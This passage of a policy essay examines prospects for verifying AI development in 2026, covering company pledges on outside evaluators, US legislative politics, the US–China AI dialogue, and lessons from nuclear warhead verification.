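AI companies have asked for some forms of outside checking. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match this. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for American legislation. The outline would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" and let the government block models it considered unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei still opposed a pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

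The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards so that more cautious developers would not be at a disadvantage (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). Avoiding that disadvantage is a practical reason for a company to want its rivals inspected. But a call for shared standards does not settle who would check compliance or what tools they would use.

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court could enforce the accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

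Congress may take a different view. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligent AI in September. The Democrats won both houses in November, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so an override would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) suggests that Congress might restrict chip exports before the new members take their seats. Export restrictions would not require a new system for verifying what the chips compute.

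In September, the United States and China announced an AI dialogue that was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to use it to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and for keeping humans in command (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). The two countries had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

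After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement included this. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Military AI is also the area that would be hardest to check, and Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on AI weapons even after five years of serious effort.

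None of this amounts to a negotiating mandate like the one Obama and Medvedev gave their negotiators in 2009. The announced agenda for the US–China dialogue does not include limits on training, declarations of data centres or inspections. Officials can exchange testing methods or report an accident without counting chips. Even the Helsinki statement of 1997 was more specific, and its promises on warheads were still not fulfilled.

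### Shelved again, or useful to somebody else

If AI verification follows the same course as warhead verification, researchers will build better prototypes, governments will praise them, and leaders will sign agreements that do not need the prototypes. A government might accept a limit on training that its companies already meet and then see no reason to check it. Powell made almost the same argument in defending the Moscow Treaty. Trump's opposition to regulation makes this outcome more likely in the next two years.

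AI verification could have customers even without a treaty, whereas warhead detectors for foreign inspectors were useful only if governments agreed to inspections. Some of the security features that could support AI verification are already common because they protect chip users' data. Regulators could use computing records to check whether a developer had reported a large training run. Insurers might want similar evidence before covering an AI company, though this is more speculative. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it might replace some export bans with narrower rules, which could let American chipmakers sell more.

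These customers could finance much of the development and testing that warhead-verification devices lacked, but not necessarily the features that matter most between rival states. An American regulator can question employees and take a company to court, so it does not need a sensor that Chinese engineers also trust. Evaluators with employee-like access do not need an information barrier. Similarly, the American teams that measured warheads at Pantex in the 1990s never had to convince a foreign inspector.

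Several developments would suggest that governments are shelving AI verification:

- The US–China dialogue keeps meeting but discusses only testing methods and incident alerts.
- Governments announce a limit on AI training and leave each country to check its own compliance.
- Researchers publish new designs, but nobody pays independent teams to try to defeat the existing ones.
- Congress tightens chip exports without offering easier terms to buyers who accept monitoring.

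A law requiring developers to keep computing records that an outsider could test would be a good sign for domestic uses of verification, as would chipmakers selling monitoring features because customers asked for them. Neither would show that rival governments trusted the equipment. A joint trial, like the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, would be better evidence of that. American and Chinese engineers could monitor the training of an unimportant model in each other's data centres and try to deceive each other, without revealing a valuable secret or waiting for a treaty.
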